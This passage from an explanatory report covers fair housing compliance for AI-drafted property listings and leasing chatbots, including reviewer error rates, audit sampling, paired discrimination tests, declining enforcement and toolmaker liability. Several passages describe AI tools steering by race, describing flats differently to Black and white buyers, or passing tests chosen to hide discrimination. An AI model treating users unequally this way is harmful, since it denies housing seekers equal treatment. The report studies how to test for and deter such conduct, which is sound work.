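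The reviewer needs authority to ask the landlord questions and to hold the listing until he answers. She also needs a lawyer to consult, much as HUD's staff in 1995 needed headquarters' approval for phrases that depended on context. If she and the lawyer settle a recurring question, the lawyer can add the answer to the rules.

The audit covers drafts that the gate passed, because nobody else reads them. If a share p of those drafts is unlawful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is:

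P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier 1,000-draft example, about 0.6% of the drafts that passed the gate were unlawful. A random sample of 100 such drafts would contain no violation more than half the time, while a sample of about 490 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding no violations in an audit of 300 drafts is still compatible with a violation rate of nearly 1%. Lawyers can use their time better by checking extra drafts of the kinds known to cause problems, such as those that describe neighbors, while keeping a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

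### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The California and North Carolina regulators tell brokers to check AI output but give no evidence that such checks work. No published study appears to have measured how often human reviewers catch unlawful phrases in AI-written advertisements.

Evidence from other tasks gives some reason to trust human checking and some to doubt it. The official examiners in the Polish study caught serious errors that GPT-4o had missed, but they were specialists marking an exam, and an agent with forty listings to post has less time and training. Employers in Wiles and Horton's experiment spent less time writing when they had an AI draft, though the study did not measure how carefully they read it.

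A careless reviewer can make the result worse than the gate alone. In the same example, the gate flagged 185 drafts, 95 of them unlawful. Suppose a reviewer reads them all and releases the 90 lawful drafts, but also releases a fifth of the unlawful ones.

| | Published | Unlawful | Unlawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 815 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Gate, then reviewer | 924 | 24 | 2.6% |

The reviewer has released useful listings, perhaps including those that mention a wheelchair ramp, but she has also released 19 unlawful ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

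An organization can measure a reviewer's error rates by mixing listings with known answers into her queue. These listings should include lawful phrases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only violations. The organization could also ask her to record her own verdict before she sees the model's, so that she doesn't agree with it by default.

### Paired tests

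A tester could check a leasing chatbot for unequal treatment by asking it for a two-bedroom flat twice, mentioning a voucher in one request and a salary in the other. The law firm Spencer Fane's *The next frontier of fair housing risk* points out that anyone can test these chatbots remotely, quickly and anonymously, and that each exchange leaves a written record.

A single pair proves little, so testers should repeat the requests many times and compare the rates with a standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests that received an offer to view the flat, n is the number of requests in each group, and p is the overall share:

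z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If 9 of 10 salaried testers get an offer and 6 of 10 testers with vouchers do, z is about 1.5, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 45 of 50 and 30 of 50, the rates are the same, but z is about 3.5 and chance is a poor explanation. A lawyer must still decide whether the difference is unlawful.

Testers also have to imitate how people use the system. In *The Fair Housing Question*, Larsen (2026) reports on a seminar for Wisconsin agents and quotes Michael Akinwumi, the National Fair Housing Alliance's chief AI officer, as warning that racial steering gets worse "the more you tell the system". A test without user profiles would miss that effect.

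Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that a model that treats groups alike in single questions may not do so in a longer conversation, and that changing a setting that controls how it samples words can change the result. Small changes in a test procedure can also produce different findings. A company could therefore choose, even unintentionally, a test that its discriminatory system passes. To reduce that risk, it should choose the prompts, settings and number of runs before it sees any results.

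### Who enforces the law now

Outside checks matter more when companies have little reason to fear an investigation. The fullest recent figures come from the National Fair Housing Alliance's October 2026 report. The Alliance lobbies for stronger enforcement and its members depend partly on federal grants, which is a reason to read its explanations carefully, but its counts are still useful.

The Alliance's total of 20,805 complaints for 2025 excludes complaints handled by HUD and the state and local agencies that HUD helps fund. For 2024, when the Alliance had their data, National Mortgage News' *Fair housing complaints stay near historic peak in 2024* reported a total of 32,321. HUD and those agencies handled about a quarter of the 2024 complaints.

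Disability was the basis of 11,543 of the complaints counted in 2025, or 55%, according to *No Data, No Funding, No Enforcement* (2026), a summary by the disability rights group DREDF. This is another reason to avoid gates that delete accessibility details.

Federal enforcement has shrunk. DREDF reports that HUD's fair housing office has about a third of the staff it had in January 2025. The Justice Department filed 31 fair housing cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 44, and only five of them after January 2025. Its "pattern or practice" cases, which can change how a whole company operates, fell from 21 to three. That kind of case would suit a large landlord whose tool repeats an unlawful phrase in every city.

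Private groups have lost capacity too. Of the 62 member organizations that told NFHA about funding disruptions, 58 reduced services and 15 cut back or stopped their testing programs. NFHA (2026) states that the administration has eliminated all funding for the federal program that supports these groups. In August, Smith (2026) reported that an NFHA-led coalition of 79 organizations opposed HUD's redesigned, English-only discrimination complaint form, objecting that it would shut out nine percent of the public.

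HUD says its policy changes return to the statute and reduce compliance burdens. It now prioritizes intentional discrimination against genuine buyers and renters, so a complaint based on paired testers, who are not looking for a home, would presumably rank low. HUD does not appear to have explained publicly why it withheld the complaint data.

AI is now routine in real estate. Pipitone's *These 2 types of Realtors are emerging in the AI era* (2026) cites surveys in which 82% of real estate agents use it, while Akinwumi's figures were 42% of Realtors weekly and 69% monthly. Davis's *Brokerage AI adoption rises, productivity gains remain uneven* (2026) reports that 97% of brokerages have adopted AI and that agents use it mainly for marketing. Leasing software is spreading too. EliseAI, which makes leasing assistants, says its platform serves about one in six US apartments, according to the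 SmarterArticles blog post *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026).

NFHA calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation" and includes federal housing agencies among AI's users. Its report has a section on AI incidents, but a violation rate can't be calculated from a list of known incidents. Someone would need to know how many advertisements the tools had written and check a sample of them.

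### Whether toolmakers need duties of their own

The case for relying on existing law is that it already makes someone responsible, usually the person who knows most about the property. A landlord, unlike the model's developer, knows whether his building is for older persons. He also can't escape liability by blaming the software, so he has a reason to check the draft or buy a better tool.

California took that approach when it regulated AI-altered property photographs. Since January 1, 2026, agents and brokers have had to clearly disclose digital changes to a property's appearance and make the original image available. The California Association of Realtors notes that this obligation falls on licensees. The rule doesn't cover the wording of a listing, which is subject to the state's ordinary discrimination and advertising laws. The state's attorney general has issued an advisory on how existing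 laws apply to AI.

Wolak (2026), in *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*, reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association has called for a single AI framework and supports human oversight of AI systems.

Others want the companies that build the tools to bear more responsibility. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should hold chatbot makers accountable for harm their text causes. NFHA (2025) called for mandatory fairness audits of AI and federal transparency standards. Zollo and colleagues explain that the European Union already places obligations on both the developers of AI systems and the organizations that use them.

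Existing law is weakest where the advertiser can't see the problem. A landlord can read his own listing and remove "adult building", but he can't tell that the tool describes similar flats differently to Black and white buyers, because he never sees the answers it gives them. The toolmaker can compare those answers, and can also correct a repeated phrase for all its customers at once. Penalizing landlords one at a time produces the same correction more slowly, especially with fewer investigators.

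That argument supports a duty to test more clearly than it supports liability for every unlawful draft. A company liable for each one might make its tool delete anything that seems related to a protected class, including any mention of the wheelchair ramp. It would also pay for some errors that only the landlord could have prevented, such as a false statement about his tenants' ages.

But mandatory tests could give false assurance if the law let companies design their own. Zollo and colleagues argue that reliable test methods have to come before detailed regulation. Paired tests for vouchers or family status seem simple enough to require sooner, if toolmakers publish the prompts, settings and number of runs so that a fair housing group could repeat the tests.
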